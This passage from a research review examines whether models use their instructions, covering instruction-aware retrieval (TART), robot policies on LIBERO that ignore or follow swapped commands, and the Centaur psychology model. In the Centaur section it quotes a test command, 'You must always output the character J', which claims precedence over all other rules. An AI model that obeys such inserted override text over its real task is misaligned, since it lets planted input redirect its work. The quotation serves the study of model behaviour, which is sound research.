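Four years earlier, Asai, Schick and colleagues (2022) had found in *Task-aware Retrieval with Instructions* that wrong instructions did lower the accuracy of their model, TART. The table gives TART's scores out of 100 on three datasets. A score is higher when relevant texts appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Task | Correct instruction | Wrong instruction | No instruction |
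|---|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence for scientific claims | 75.7 | 74.0 | 69.1 |
| Finding counterarguments | 50.6 | 47.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding arguments on debate questions | 29.6 | 26.7 | 22.1 |

Wrong instructions lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points, much less than leaving the instruction out did. Asai and colleagues did not test gibberish, and their wrong instructions were only mildly wrong. For scientific claims, the wrong instruction asked for a Wikipedia paragraph, instead of a scientific abstract, to check the claim.

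The loss may be larger without an instruction partly because the model was trained on input that included one. Over nine datasets, TART averaged 44.1 with instructions and 36.2 when Asai and colleagues removed them only at test time. A version they trained and tested without instructions averaged 41.1.

The contrast with the keystroke result is smaller than it looks. Asai and colleagues compared a correct instruction with a single wrong one on each dataset, whereas Myntti and colleagues checked whether any of 40 unsuitable instructions came near the top. The best of 40 unsuitable instructions is much more likely to beat a correct one than a single unsuitable instruction chosen in advance would be. In both studies, suitable instructions were better on average.

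But TART's design also gave instructions more influence. The version in these tests is a cross-encoder, which reads the instruction, the query and a candidate text together to score the candidate. The instruction can therefore change how the model judges each text, whereas an embedding model computes the text's vector before it sees the instruction. Cross-encoders are too slow to read millions of texts, so TART only reorders the best 100 that a simpler model finds.

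The training data also contained wrong texts that only the instruction could rule out. For questions that needed an answer from the web, for example, some of these texts were similar questions, which served the same purpose as Myntti and colleagues' paraphrases. Leaving such texts out of training hardly changed TART's scores on ordinary tests, but it lowered them when Asai and colleagues pooled the texts for six tasks with many Wikipedia passages, making 3.7 million in all.

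In this mixed pool, TART could return different kinds of text for the same query, depending on the instruction. For the query "When did the kim family come to power?", it returned a Wikipedia passage about Kim's rise in North Korea when told to find an answer, and a more specific version of the question when told to find a similar question. On the task of finding reworded questions, it scored 90.5 with instructions and 59.3 without them at test time.

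### When an instruction moves the ranking too little

A model can respond to an instruction and still return the wrong text. *When Direction Matters* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with pairs of documents and, for each pair, instructions that called for opposite choices. A model passed an item only if it chose the correct document under every instruction.

Seven retrieval models passed 98.6% of items on average when the instructions named different visible attributes, such as the intended audience. They passed 92.3% when the instructions swapped which of two features to include and which to exclude, and 1.5% when the instructions reversed a relation, such as from "A causes B" to "B causes A". A program that only matches keywords passed every visible-attribute item and none of the others, so surface cues were enough to pass the visible-attribute items.

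Random guessing would pass 6.25% of the items with reversed relations. The models did worse because they tended to prefer the same document whatever the instruction, which always fails one half of the item. Suppose a model's score for the first document exceeds its score for the second by *m* + *e* under one instruction and by *m* − *e* under the opposite one. Here *m* is the model's standing preference and *e* is the effect of the instruction. The first difference has to be positive and the second negative, so the model succeeds only if

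*e* > |*m*|.

Wu and Zhang found that reversing the relation often moved the scores in the right direction, but usually by too little to overcome the existing preference. A 4-billion-parameter cross-encoder did better, passing 29.2% of these items.

The same inequality could explain why the smaller Qwen3-Embedding does well on some instructions but fails the paraphrase test. In *Lend Me Your Eyes*, Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) tested it with a customer's message and two candidates, one with the same emotion and one with the same intent. The instruction determined which candidate should be closer to the message. The model scored 190, where 100 means ignoring the instruction and 200 means always following it. Each candidate matches the message in one respect, so the model's standing preference between them is probably small. A paraphrase matches a question in nearly every respect, so the instruction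 has to overcome a much larger preference. The fall to 1.4% on SQuAD therefore doesn't show that the instruction had no effect.

*Answer is All You Need* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the emotion and intent test. It scores models by the harmonic mean of their success rates under the two instructions. A model that ignores the instruction and succeeds at a rate *p* under one must succeed at 1 − *p* under the other, so its harmonic mean is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. Instructor scored 48.0%, so it showed no sign of using the instruction. Newer models have clearly improved on this test.

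The improvement didn't extend to a test in which each pair of sentences had its own question. There, Qwen3-Embedding did no better than a model that ignored the questions. Luo and Chatziafratis speculate that training with a single instruction for a whole task teaches a model to shift all of that task's vectors rather than pick out the words that matter for a particular question.

### Unrelated prompts and the information in a vector

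Another way to test a prompt is to measure how much useful information the resulting vector contains. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) did this in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* with three older language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used 26 templates. Twenty were written for four tasks, such as detecting sentiment or toxic comments, with five templates per task. Another five were made of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?", and the last was the text alone. For each template, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct label from the vectors.

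Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy found no consistent connection between a prompt's relevance and the probe's accuracy. Unrelated prompts and random words sometimes helped, and relevant prompts sometimes made results worse. However, none of the three models they tested was instruction-tuned, and they caution that larger, tuned models may behave differently.

A probe can also miss changes that matter for retrieval, because it is trained on labelled examples to pick out the relevant parts of the vector. Luo and Chatziafratis asked a chat model a question about a text, then used its attention weights for each word to change how embedding models combined the words into a vector. When the question was where the news happened, the score for grouping news articles by country rose by 15 to 27 points out of 100. A probe's accuracy at identifying the country, which was already 94% to 96%, changed by no more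 than a point.

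## Robot policies given gibberish or another task's command

A vision-language-action policy is a model that controls a robot. It takes camera images and a written command, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs the robot's next few movements. It repeats this with new images until it finishes the task or runs out of time. Developers usually start with a pretrained model that can answer questions about images, and fine-tune it to imitate recordings of people steering the robot.

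If every recording from a particular kitchen shows someone putting a bowl on the stove, a policy can infer the task from the images alone, which makes the command redundant. Retrieval instructions were similarly redundant when the pool contained only answers.

### How much the scene reveals in LIBERO

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tasks to study how robots learn one task after another, and grouped them into suites. Later researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects start in slightly different positions, as *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

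The suites differ in how much information the command adds to the images. In *LangForce*, Lian and colleagues measured this by training two policies on all four suites, one with commands and one without. The table shows each policy's success rate in per cent.

| Suite | What the tasks have in common | What distinguishes them | Trained with commands | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | One scene with the same objects | The command | 97.4 | 9.8 |
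| Object | Putting something in a basket | The target, which has its own set of surrounding objects | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Spatial | Putting a black bowl on a plate | Where the objects start | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Long | Several steps, such as putting two objects in a basket | Mostly the scene | 92.0 | 86.0 |

On Goal, the policy trained without commands did about as well as a policy that always performs the same task out of the ten. The command adds about 3.3 bits of information on Goal and almost none on Object.

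Each scene in Spatial contains two identical bowls, but each task has its own layout, so a policy can learn from the layout which bowl to pick up. The 90.2% success rate without commands shows that this usually works. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), which examines LIBERO's task files, nevertheless describes the command as what selects the bowl. It also reports that eight of the nine scenes in Long have only one task.

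Liu and colleagues had already seen a sign of this redundancy in 2023, when they replaced the task descriptions in Long with labels such as "Task 5" in both training and testing. They found no significant difference in how well the robot learned, and suggest that the descriptions only served to tell the tasks apart. Since the scene nearly always identifies the task in Long, even the labels may have been unnecessary.

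### Early tests with gibberish and blank commands

Parekh and colleagues ran their random-word and random-letter tests on VIMA-Bench, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. A typical command is "Put the ... on the ...", with a picture of an object in each gap. With random letters, it might become "HVitSn ... RVe Fmot ...", with both pictures still in place.

The table shows success rates in per cent for four designs. Two represent each object separately, and two divide the images into patches. The designs also differ in how they combine the command with the robot's view of the tabletop.

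| Design | Practised tasks, intact | Random words | Random letters | New tasks, intact | Random words | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, cross-attention | 82.7 | 56.7 | 50.8 | 48.0 | 22.9 | 33.8 |
| Objects, concatenation | 80.4 | 56.7 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 26.4 | 23.9 |
| Patches, cross-attention | 63.9 | 45.2 | 46.7 | 20.4 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| Patches, concatenation | 67.1 | 45.9 | 44.3 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 19.0 |

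On practised tasks, the policies kept between 56% and 73% of their successes. This is far above chance, but the pictures still showed which objects to use and in what order. A person given two pictures surrounded by gibberish might also try putting the first object on the second.

When Parekh and colleagues masked the pictures in the instructions and left the words intact, the two patch-based designs did as well as before on tasks they had been trained on, scoring 64.8% and 67.1%. "Put the ... on the ..." doesn't name any object, so these policies must have used the scene to determine what to move.

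Given random words as instructions, the two object-based designs lost about half their successes on new tasks, compared with about 30% on practised ones. That difference would be expected if new tasks depend more on their instructions, but the patch-based designs didn't show it, and random letters produced no consistent pattern.

In the best-known example of a robot acting on gibberish, Zhou and colleagues replaced the command "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", and the robot moved in nearly the same way. It also reached for the usual spot when they removed the salad dressing, and grasped a can of soup when they put one where the dressing had been. The example covers only one task, which comes from Object, where the policy doesn't need the command.

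Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested blank commands on all four suites. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open OpenVLA model, did about as well on the Object suite with blank commands as with the original ones. The researchers also replaced commands such as "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce". Success on the new task fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object.

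They conclude from this that policies tend to ignore commands completely, which their own results contradict. Rewording the commands would not affect a policy that ignored them, but it lowered success by an average of 25.3 points across ten models, and by 49.7 points for the original OpenVLA.

Fang, Feng and colleagues give separate figures for each suite in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026). They also tested π<sub>0</sub> and its successor π<sub>0.5</sub>, two policies from the company Physical Intelligence. Each cell shows the success rate in per cent with the normal command, then with no command.

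| Policy | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9, 10.0 | 98.4, 98.2 | 97.6, 83.2 | 94.5, 85.0 |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 95.8, 3.4 | 98.8, 26.8 | 96.8, 28.0 | 85.2, 15.6 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 98.0, 10.2 | 98.2, 56.6 | 98.8, 68.2 | 92.4, 71.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT lost most of its success on Goal but little on the other suites, as expected from their design. Fei and colleagues had written that blank commands did significant harm only on Long because, they said, long tasks need more guidance. Fang and colleagues' results don't support this.

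Lian and colleagues' policy succeeded on Object 99.6% of the time without ever receiving a command, so missing information can't explain the other two policies' losses there. π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>0.5</sub> may have learned to use the command although they didn't need it, or a blank command may have been so unfamiliar that it disrupted their movements. Giving the policies another task's command helps separate these explanations, because the sentence itself is familiar.

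### Setting the command against the scene

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) made the command and the scene disagree slightly to see which one the policy followed. They borrowed the method from research on human perception, where an experimenter can, for example, do the same with sight and touch to find out how much people rely on each.

Each episode began with the objects arranged for one task, but the policy received the command for another task that was possible in the same scene. The simulator checked the goals of every task in the suite and recorded the first one the robot achieved. This record shows whether the robot obeyed the command, performed the scene's usual task or achieved nothing, whereas a plain success rate would count the last two outcomes together as failures.

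They also tested the commands in their original form, paraphrased, with 30% of the words deleted, reduced to content words, and replaced with random letters or an empty string. In all, they ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π<sub>0.5</sub>. Spatial has no swapped commands, because all its tasks have the same goal.

On Goal, both policies nearly always followed the swapped command. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which they completed that command's task. For OpenVLA-OFT, each figure is based on 450 episodes and has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

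| Swapped command on Goal | OpenVLA-OFT | π<sub>0.5</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97 | 97 |
| Paraphrase | 97 | 96 |
| Content words only | 74 | 82 |
| 30% of words deleted | 67 | 77 |
| Random letters or empty | 10 to 13 | 7 to 12 |

When given random letters or an empty command, OpenVLA-OFT usually performed one default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. A robot that always performs the same one of ten equally likely tasks will succeed 10% of the time, so the remaining successes are not evidence that the robot was still using information from the command. The same was true of π<sub>0.5</sub>.

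When given another task's command on Object, OpenVLA-OFT completed that task in at most 1% of episodes, even when the command kept its original wording and the object it named was in view. It instead put the scene's usual object in the basket in 97% to 100% of episodes. It also completed the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of episodes when gibberish replaced that task's command.

These results came from separate versions of OpenVLA-OFT, each fine-tuned on one suite. The difference might have arisen because the Object version had never trained on a suite where the command mattered, so Xie and Alanwar also tested a single version trained on all four suites. It followed 98% of swapped commands on Goal and none on Object, which means that training on Goal, where it needed the command, hadn't taught it to use the command on Object.

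The second policy, π<sub>0.5</sub>, behaved differently on Object. Given another task's command, it completed that task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. When the command that matched the scene was made unreadable, its success rate fell to between 62% and 72%. π<sub>0.5</sub> did worse when the command and the scene disagreed, and it still used a command that its training had made redundant, so redundancy alone doesn't determine whether a policy ignores its command.

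The Spatial results fall between those for Goal and Object. With unreadable commands, the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained only on Spatial succeeded 61% to 64% of the time, the version trained on all four suites 82% to 86%, and π<sub>0.5</sub> 76% to 79%. The Spatial-only version almost always succeeded at some tasks and almost always failed at others. One possible reason is that it always chose the same bowl in a given layout, which was sometimes the wrong one.

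Blurring the camera images had a more uniform effect, since a robot needs to locate an object before it can pick it up, however clear the command is. On Goal, heavy blurring and noise reduced obedience to the original sentence from 97% to 11%, and by the same proportion when the command was damaged.

### Ignoring a command and failing to carry it out

In the 42% of episodes in which π<sub>0.5</sub> completed neither task, the policy may have reached for the newly named object and missed, because the demonstrations never show the robot picking up that object from its position in that scene. Zhou and colleagues found that moving an object far enough from its usual place reduced success to zero for OpenVLA, π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>0.5</sub>. Such failed attempts wouldn't affect the conclusion about OpenVLA-OFT on Object, because that policy completed a different task almost every time.

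Fang and colleagues separate attempts from successes by recording whether the gripper touches the named object. They built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 alternative tasks in LIBERO's scenes. Xie and Alanwar based their swapped commands on its design. The table gives average percentages. A robot can touch both objects in one episode, so the first two columns can add up to more than 100.

| Policy | Touched the named object | Touched the usual object | Completed the new task | Completed the usual task |
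|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

Both π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>0.5</sub> touched the right object two to three times as often as they completed the new task, so success rates understate how often they responded to the command. But all three performed the usual task much more often than the new one.

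In the 15 tasks that involve background objects, Fang and colleagues also removed the usual target from the scene. The three policies' average rate of touching the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success doubled from 20% to 40%. The usual object had evidently been drawing the robot away from the right one. But some of the gain could be due to chance, since a robot with fewer objects to choose from is more likely to touch the right one.

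All ten Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so a swapped command there produces a combination of scene and command that the policy has practised. This makes it almost an ordinary test of the second task, and the 97% success rate is close to OpenVLA-OFT's normal score of 97.9%. On Object, a swapped command produces a combination that never occurred in training. The comparison between the suites therefore varies both whether the policy needed the command during training and whether it has practised carrying out that command in that scene.

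Other evidence suggests that policies use commands on Goal mainly to select a practised behaviour. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports that altered commands on Goal led π<sub>0.5</sub> to perform other demonstrated tasks, even when those tasks didn't match the command. Zhou and colleagues' robot could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one command. A policy that had learned ten sentences as names for ten routines would behave this way, though paraphrases of those sentences seem to work too.

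*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tests whether a command can influence how a robot performs a task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a correction of one or two sentences for each failed attempt, based on a video of it. Publicly available policies recovered from fewer failures with the corrections than when they retried without them, apparently because the extra text hurt performance more than the advice helped.

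### A coloured square that the policy never learned to use

The evidence from comparing suites is only correlational, because Object and Goal differ in their movements and objects as well as in whether the command is redundant. To test whether redundancy is the cause, Xie and Alanwar made the command redundant on Goal, where policies normally depend on it.

They painted a small square in the corner of the main camera image in every training frame, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The colour identified the task perfectly, so a policy could have learned the colours instead of the commands. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on these images for 15,005 steps and, as a control, fine-tuned another policy on the same demonstrations without squares.

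When its command was swapped so that it disagreed with the square, the first policy obeyed the command in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the control. Redundancy alone therefore did not make the policy ignore its command. The policy had hardly learned to use the square. When the command was unreadable and only the square identified the task, it performed the right task 7% to 8% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for the control, which had no square. Removing the square or changing its colour made a difference of no more than five percentage points.

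Xie and Alanwar attribute this to OpenVLA's pretraining, which had already taught it to connect commands with movements. It could therefore soon predict the demonstrated movements from the command, which left little error for the square to correct. In their view, a policy learns to use whichever source of information reduces the training error first. On Object, this would be the layout, which the part of the model that processes images already represents well. They compare this to the Stroop effect, in which fluent readers are slower to name the colour of green ink when it spells "red", while children who can't read yet are not slowed.

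The experiment doesn't establish this, though it is plausible and fits the earlier point that a model with two equally reliable sources may use the easier one. The square covered only 1/64 of one camera image, and the policy also received a second camera view without it. Xie and Alanwar didn't train a policy with the square and no command, so it isn't clear that this method could have taught OpenVLA to use the square at all. If it couldn't, the result is weak evidence about competition between the square and the command.

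The explanation also has to cover Object, where OpenVLA had the same pretraining but still ignored its commands after fine-tuning. If the explanation is right, the layout must have been even easier for the model to use than the commands when fine-tuning began. Xie and Alanwar infer this from the outcome rather than measuring it. A more direct test would use a visual cue that the model already represents well, such as a different table or room for each task.

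The same paper describes the opposite imbalance in models that answer questions about images. Six models estimated a marker's position on a ruler from an image and a sentence that gave a range. When the two disagreed, between 39% and 78% of the answers were the midpoint of the range. Xie and Alanwar suggest that both imbalances arise because one input often predicts the output well enough to make the other unnecessary. That input is the text in question answering and the image in robot data.

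### Repairs tried in 2026

Some proposed fixes change how a policy is trained, while others amplify the command's effect while the robot is running. Their reported gains are hard to compare because many tests don't require the robot to obey an unusual command.

Lian and colleagues' method, also called LangForce, rewards movements that reveal the command. Let *a* be a movement, *v* the images and *l* the command. The method raises

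log [π(*a* | *v*, *l*) / *p*(*a* | *v*)] = log *p*(*l* | *a*, *v*) − log *p*(*l* | *v*),

where π(*a* | *v*, *l*) is the probability of the movement given both images and command. The right-hand side measures how much easier it is to guess the command after seeing the movement. On Goal, the scene alone leaves ten equally likely commands, so the probability of guessing correctly is 1/10. If the arm moves towards the stove and only two tasks involve the stove, the probability rises to 1/2, and the movement earns a reward of log 5.

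To estimate these quantities, the model processes each example in two orders. It reads from left to right and summarises what it has read in 64 special tokens, which can reflect only the images if they come before the command, but both the images and the command if they come after it. When running, the robot uses only the order that puts the tokens after the command, so the method doesn't slow it down.

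The table compares LangForce with the same type of policy under ordinary training.

| Test | Ordinary training, % | LangForce, % |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, four simulated tasks | 55.2 | 66.5 |
| RoboCasa, 24 simulated kitchen tasks | 47.8 | 52.6 |
| Picking up vegetables with a real robot | 59.2 | 80.8 |

The vegetable test is the most relevant because the training data showed the robot picking up four different vegetables in the same scene, so the command had to identify the right one. With 120 attempts per policy, the gain is unlikely to be luck. RoboCasa is a poor test of whether a policy follows commands, since a policy trained without any commands scored 44.7%. None of the three tests gave the robot a command that conflicted with a habit.

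The formula also shows that the method offers almost no reward when the scene already identifies the command. On Object, the scene does so almost perfectly, so *p*(*l* | *v*) is close to 1 and seeing the movement can't make the command much easier to guess. Lian and colleagues regard their method as a way to make better use of existing data. For a lasting solution, they recommend collecting demonstrations of several tasks in the same scene.

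Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, combined two changes. They trained policies on many paraphrases of each command, and when the robot was running, they exaggerated the difference between the policy's preferences with and without the command. If *s* is the score of a movement, the adjusted score is

*s*(without command) + γ × [*s*(with command) − *s*(without command)],

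with γ set to 1.5 for π<sub>0</sub> and 1.25 for π<sub>0.5</sub>. Over nine kinds of intact and damaged commands in LIBERO, average success rose from 52.4% to 82.2% for π<sub>0</sub> and from 75.9% to 87.0% for π<sub>0.5</sub>.

These averages overstate the improvement in following commands, because they include gains under a blank command or "Do something", where the robot has to guess the intended task from the scene. With a blank command, π<sub>0</sub>'s success rate rose from 25.2% to 69.7% and π<sub>0.5</sub>'s from 50.1% to 70.3%. Without these two conditions, the average gains are 26.5 points for π<sub>0</sub> and 8.0 for π<sub>0.5</sub>, although some of the remaining commands had most of their words masked.

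The gain with blank commands is also odd, because the two scores in the brackets are then the same and the formula leaves the policy's preferences unchanged. The gain must have come from something else, such as a difference in training. Success with "Do something" also rose by more than 20 points for both policies, although Zhan and colleagues warn that their method may make a robot hesitate when the command is vague.

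The reworded Goal commands are a fairer test, because the scene alone doesn't determine the task and the meaning stays the same. Average success on them rose from 45.1% to 65.5% for π<sub>0</sub>, but only from 75.6% to 78.7% for π<sub>0.5</sub>. Training on paraphrases accounted for nearly all of the π<sub>0</sub> gain, reaching 66.8% without the adjusted scores.

Fang and colleagues applied a similar adjustment to the movements themselves and tested it on commands that conflict with the usual task. Suppose a policy would move the arm 10 cm to the left without a command and 8 cm to the left with one. The command shifts the movement 2 cm to the right, and tripling that shift leaves a movement of 4 cm to the left. The adjustment can help only if the command already affects the movement.

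The results on LIBERO-CF fit this. For π<sub>0.5</sub>, success on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 16.8% when the same policy supplied both movements, and to 21.7% when a separately trained policy without language supplied the movement without a command. For OpenVLA-OFT, which already barely responded to commands, the better version raised success only from 0.4% to 2.1%. The adjustment also increased the time to compute each set of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

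Fang and colleagues also tested a variant in which they randomly removed commands during training, so that one policy could act both with and without them. This cut the success rate of π<sub>0.5</sub> on the tasks involving background objects from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with the adjustment. Training with missing commands had apparently taught the policy not to rely on them.

Adding demonstrations helped more than adjusting the movements. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues trained π<sub>0.5</sub> with 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and up to two of each alternative. They tested four alternative tasks ten times each. The robot succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of the alternatives and in 22 with two demonstrations of each. Adjusting the movements raised these counts to 8 and 30.

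## Centaur told to "choose option A": a dispute over a model of human behaviour

Centaur is a language model that predicts how people behave in psychology experiments. When critics instructed it to press the same key every time, it went on predicting the keys that real participants had pressed. The critics concluded that it doesn't understand instructions. But Centaur was trained only to predict people's choices, and none of those people had received that instruction, so it is unclear whether ignoring it was a fault.

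### What Centaur learned to predict

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced the model in a preprint, *Centaur*, and *Nature* published the study in July 2025. The researchers transcribed 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, into plain text and called the collection Psych-101. Each record covers one participant's whole session, starting with the instructions and then listing, trial by trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next.

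Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on these records. Fine-tuning left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total. The training loss counted only the participants' responses. Centaur therefore learned to continue records of human behaviour rather than to carry out requests.

The measure of success is negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice, averaged over all choices. Lower is better. A model scores 0.11 nats if it gave the actual choice a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. Giving each of two keys a probability of 50% scores 0.69.

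On participants held out of the training data, Centaur averaged 0.44 and the untuned Llama 0.58. Binz and colleagues also tested cognitive models, small mathematical models that psychologists build for one kind of task, which averaged 0.56. A score of 0.44 means the model typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 means about 57%.

Centaur also did well on some experiments outside its training data. One gave a familiar task a new story about magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51 on it, compared with 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a cognitive model (lower scores are better). Another added a third slot machine to a task that had always had two. Centaur scored 0.42 on it, Llama 0.62 and the cognitive model 0.98.

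### The command to press J

In December 2025, Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether these scores depended on the instructions. They damaged the prompts for four tasks in three ways:

- They removed the instruction and kept the trial-by-trial record.
- They removed everything except the participant's past choices.
- They kept the record but replaced the instruction with a command that began "You must always output the character J" and claimed precedence over all other rules.

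The test became known through a paraphrase of its command. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gave the command as "Please choose option A" and reported that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. Strictly speaking, the test scored Centaur against the choices participants had made, not against correct answers.

A model that followed the command would have scored very badly. If it gave J a probability of 99% and the participant pressed J half the time, its average score would be about 2.3, far worse than guessing between two keys. With either the J command or no instruction at all, Centaur predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks, and better than Llama with the full prompt did on two. With only the past choices, it still predicted better than the cognitive models on two tasks.

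Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They also report that Centaur did significantly better on every task with the full prompt than with any damaged one, and suggest that this may be because the full prompt resembled the training data.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) later ran Centaur on the same tasks, damaged in similar ways. Their results show how large the effects are. In the table, lower scores are better. The scores for Llama and the cognitive models are those Binz and colleagues published for the full task.

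| Task | Guessing | Cognitive model | Llama | Centaur, full prompt | Centaur, no instruction | Centaur, list of keys and past choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 30 options, where neighbours pay similar amounts | 3.40 | 2.76 | 2.45 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 |
| Judging a value from several cues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| Learning which trees suit which garden | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
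| Learning to earn rewards across related tasks | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Removing the instruction worsened Centaur's score only slightly on the first two tasks, where it stayed well ahead of Llama. On the last task, its score worsened by 0.09, which cancelled the whole advantage that fine-tuning had given it. The gardening row is doubtful because Binz and colleagues had reported 0.38 for Centaur with the full prompt, while Gobet got 0.49 with newer software and could not trace the difference to any one component.

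### Why beating the cognitive models proves little

Liu and Ding describe their four tasks as the ones on which Centaur best captures human behaviour. In the published scores, these are the tasks on which Centaur has the largest lead over the cognitive models, but a large lead can also mean that the cognitive model is poor. On the gardening task, the cognitive model does worse than guessing. When Centaur was given only a list of keys and the past choices for that task, it did no better than guessing but still beat the cognitive model by 0.22. A lead over such a weak model is therefore little evidence of what Centaur has learned.

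Llama is a stronger baseline, but Liu and Ding compared Centaur's results on the damaged prompts only with Llama's results on the full prompt. They didn't give Llama the J command, so it isn't clear whether fine-tuning made Centaur ignore the command or whether Llama would have ignored it too.

The score with only past choices is also hard to interpret. Liu and Ding expected a model that understood the task to fall to about chance without any context, but people's habits make their choices partly predictable. If a participant repeats the previous choice 80% of the time, a model that uses this habit scores 0.50 on a two-key task, even with no information about the task. That is well below the 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). Liu and Ding list the tendency to repeat or alternate among the superficial cues that a model could exploit. In a reading test, such a cue would let a model answer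 without reading, but here the model has to predict the participant's behaviour, which includes habits.

Relying too heavily on habits is still a weakness, and Xie and Zhu (2025) had already found signs of it in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. In one test, they cut the prompt down to little more than the allowed responses and the past choices, and Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models. In the other, they kept the full task description but removed the past choices, so Centaur had to predict each trial in isolation, and it did worse than the cognitive models on some tasks. They argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from sequential patterns in people's choices, which could outweigh the influence of the task itself.

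### When a good predictor should ignore the command

Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the result doesn't refute the wider research programme, because Liu and Ding used just four tasks and Centaur did better with undamaged prompts than with damaged ones. Even so, Burr thought they had done enough to shift the burden of proof. Centaur's creators did not respond to Live Science's questions before publication.

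A more basic objection is that understanding the J command did not require Centaur to predict J. The command appeared above a real participant's record, which was full of other key presses. Someone who fully understood the command and had to predict the next key press would soon conclude that this participant was not following it.

Two presses of another key can be enough to make disobedience more likely than obedience. Suppose a predictor initially gives a 99% probability that the participant will obey, and that an obedient participant presses another key by mistake 1% of the time. A participant who is ignoring the command presses another key half the time. Each press of another key therefore multiplies the odds of disobedience by 50. After two, the odds have moved from 99 to 1 in favour of obedience to about 25 to 1 against. The sessions in Psych-101 are long, so nearly all of the predictions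 in the test come after the record includes choices that contradict the command.

In one of the four tasks, participants judged a value from several cues and answered with one of nine numbers. J was not an available response, so the instruction could not be followed.

The test therefore can't distinguish a model that failed to understand the command from one that understood it and correctly discounted it. The first choice in each session would be more informative, because no earlier behaviour would contradict the command. Centaur could also generate a whole session from the command, with its own choices replacing the participant's. If it had understood the command, it would press J throughout.

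The best comparison would be with people given the same command. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that Binz and colleagues never gave people the text versions of the experiments that Centaur processes. People mostly followed the misleading prompts in Webson, Loo and colleagues' study, so people would probably also press J if told to. If Centaur predicted their usual behaviour instead, it would fail by its own standard, which is how well it predicts what people do.

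Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as able to predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language. A psychologist might want to know how people would behave if the instructions told them to answer quickly instead of carefully, with everything else unchanged. Centaur can't help with that question if it ignores the instruction, however well it predicts the next choice in an existing record. Ignoring the J command may have been right for the training goal, but ignoring instructions would be a serious fault when simulating a new experiment.

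Some evidence suggests that Centaur does worse without a human record to guide it. Binz and colleagues fed Centaur's own choices back into the prompt and found that it behaved much like people on the horizon task, a slot-machine task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) disputes this. In a task where the better option changes partway through, some of Centaur's simulated participants never adapted. The study found a similar gap between prediction and simulation on the horizon task. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a task outside the training data in which people must notice that a sorting rule has changed, Centaur stuck with old rules much more often than people do. A model designed for the task also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

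These simulations show that predicting a real person's next choice well can depend on being given that person's previous choices. They used normal instructions, so they don't show whether Centaur would have obeyed an unusual one.

### Splitting the prompt into four parts

Liu and Ding removed either the whole instruction or nearly everything, which leaves a large gap between the two conditions. In August 2026, Oh and Gobet filled in some of that gap. They treated a prompt as four channels of information and wrote the model's task as estimating

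*P*(*C*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *I*, *S*<sub>1:*t*+1</sub>, *F*<sub>1:*t*</sub>, *C*<sub>1:*t*</sub>).

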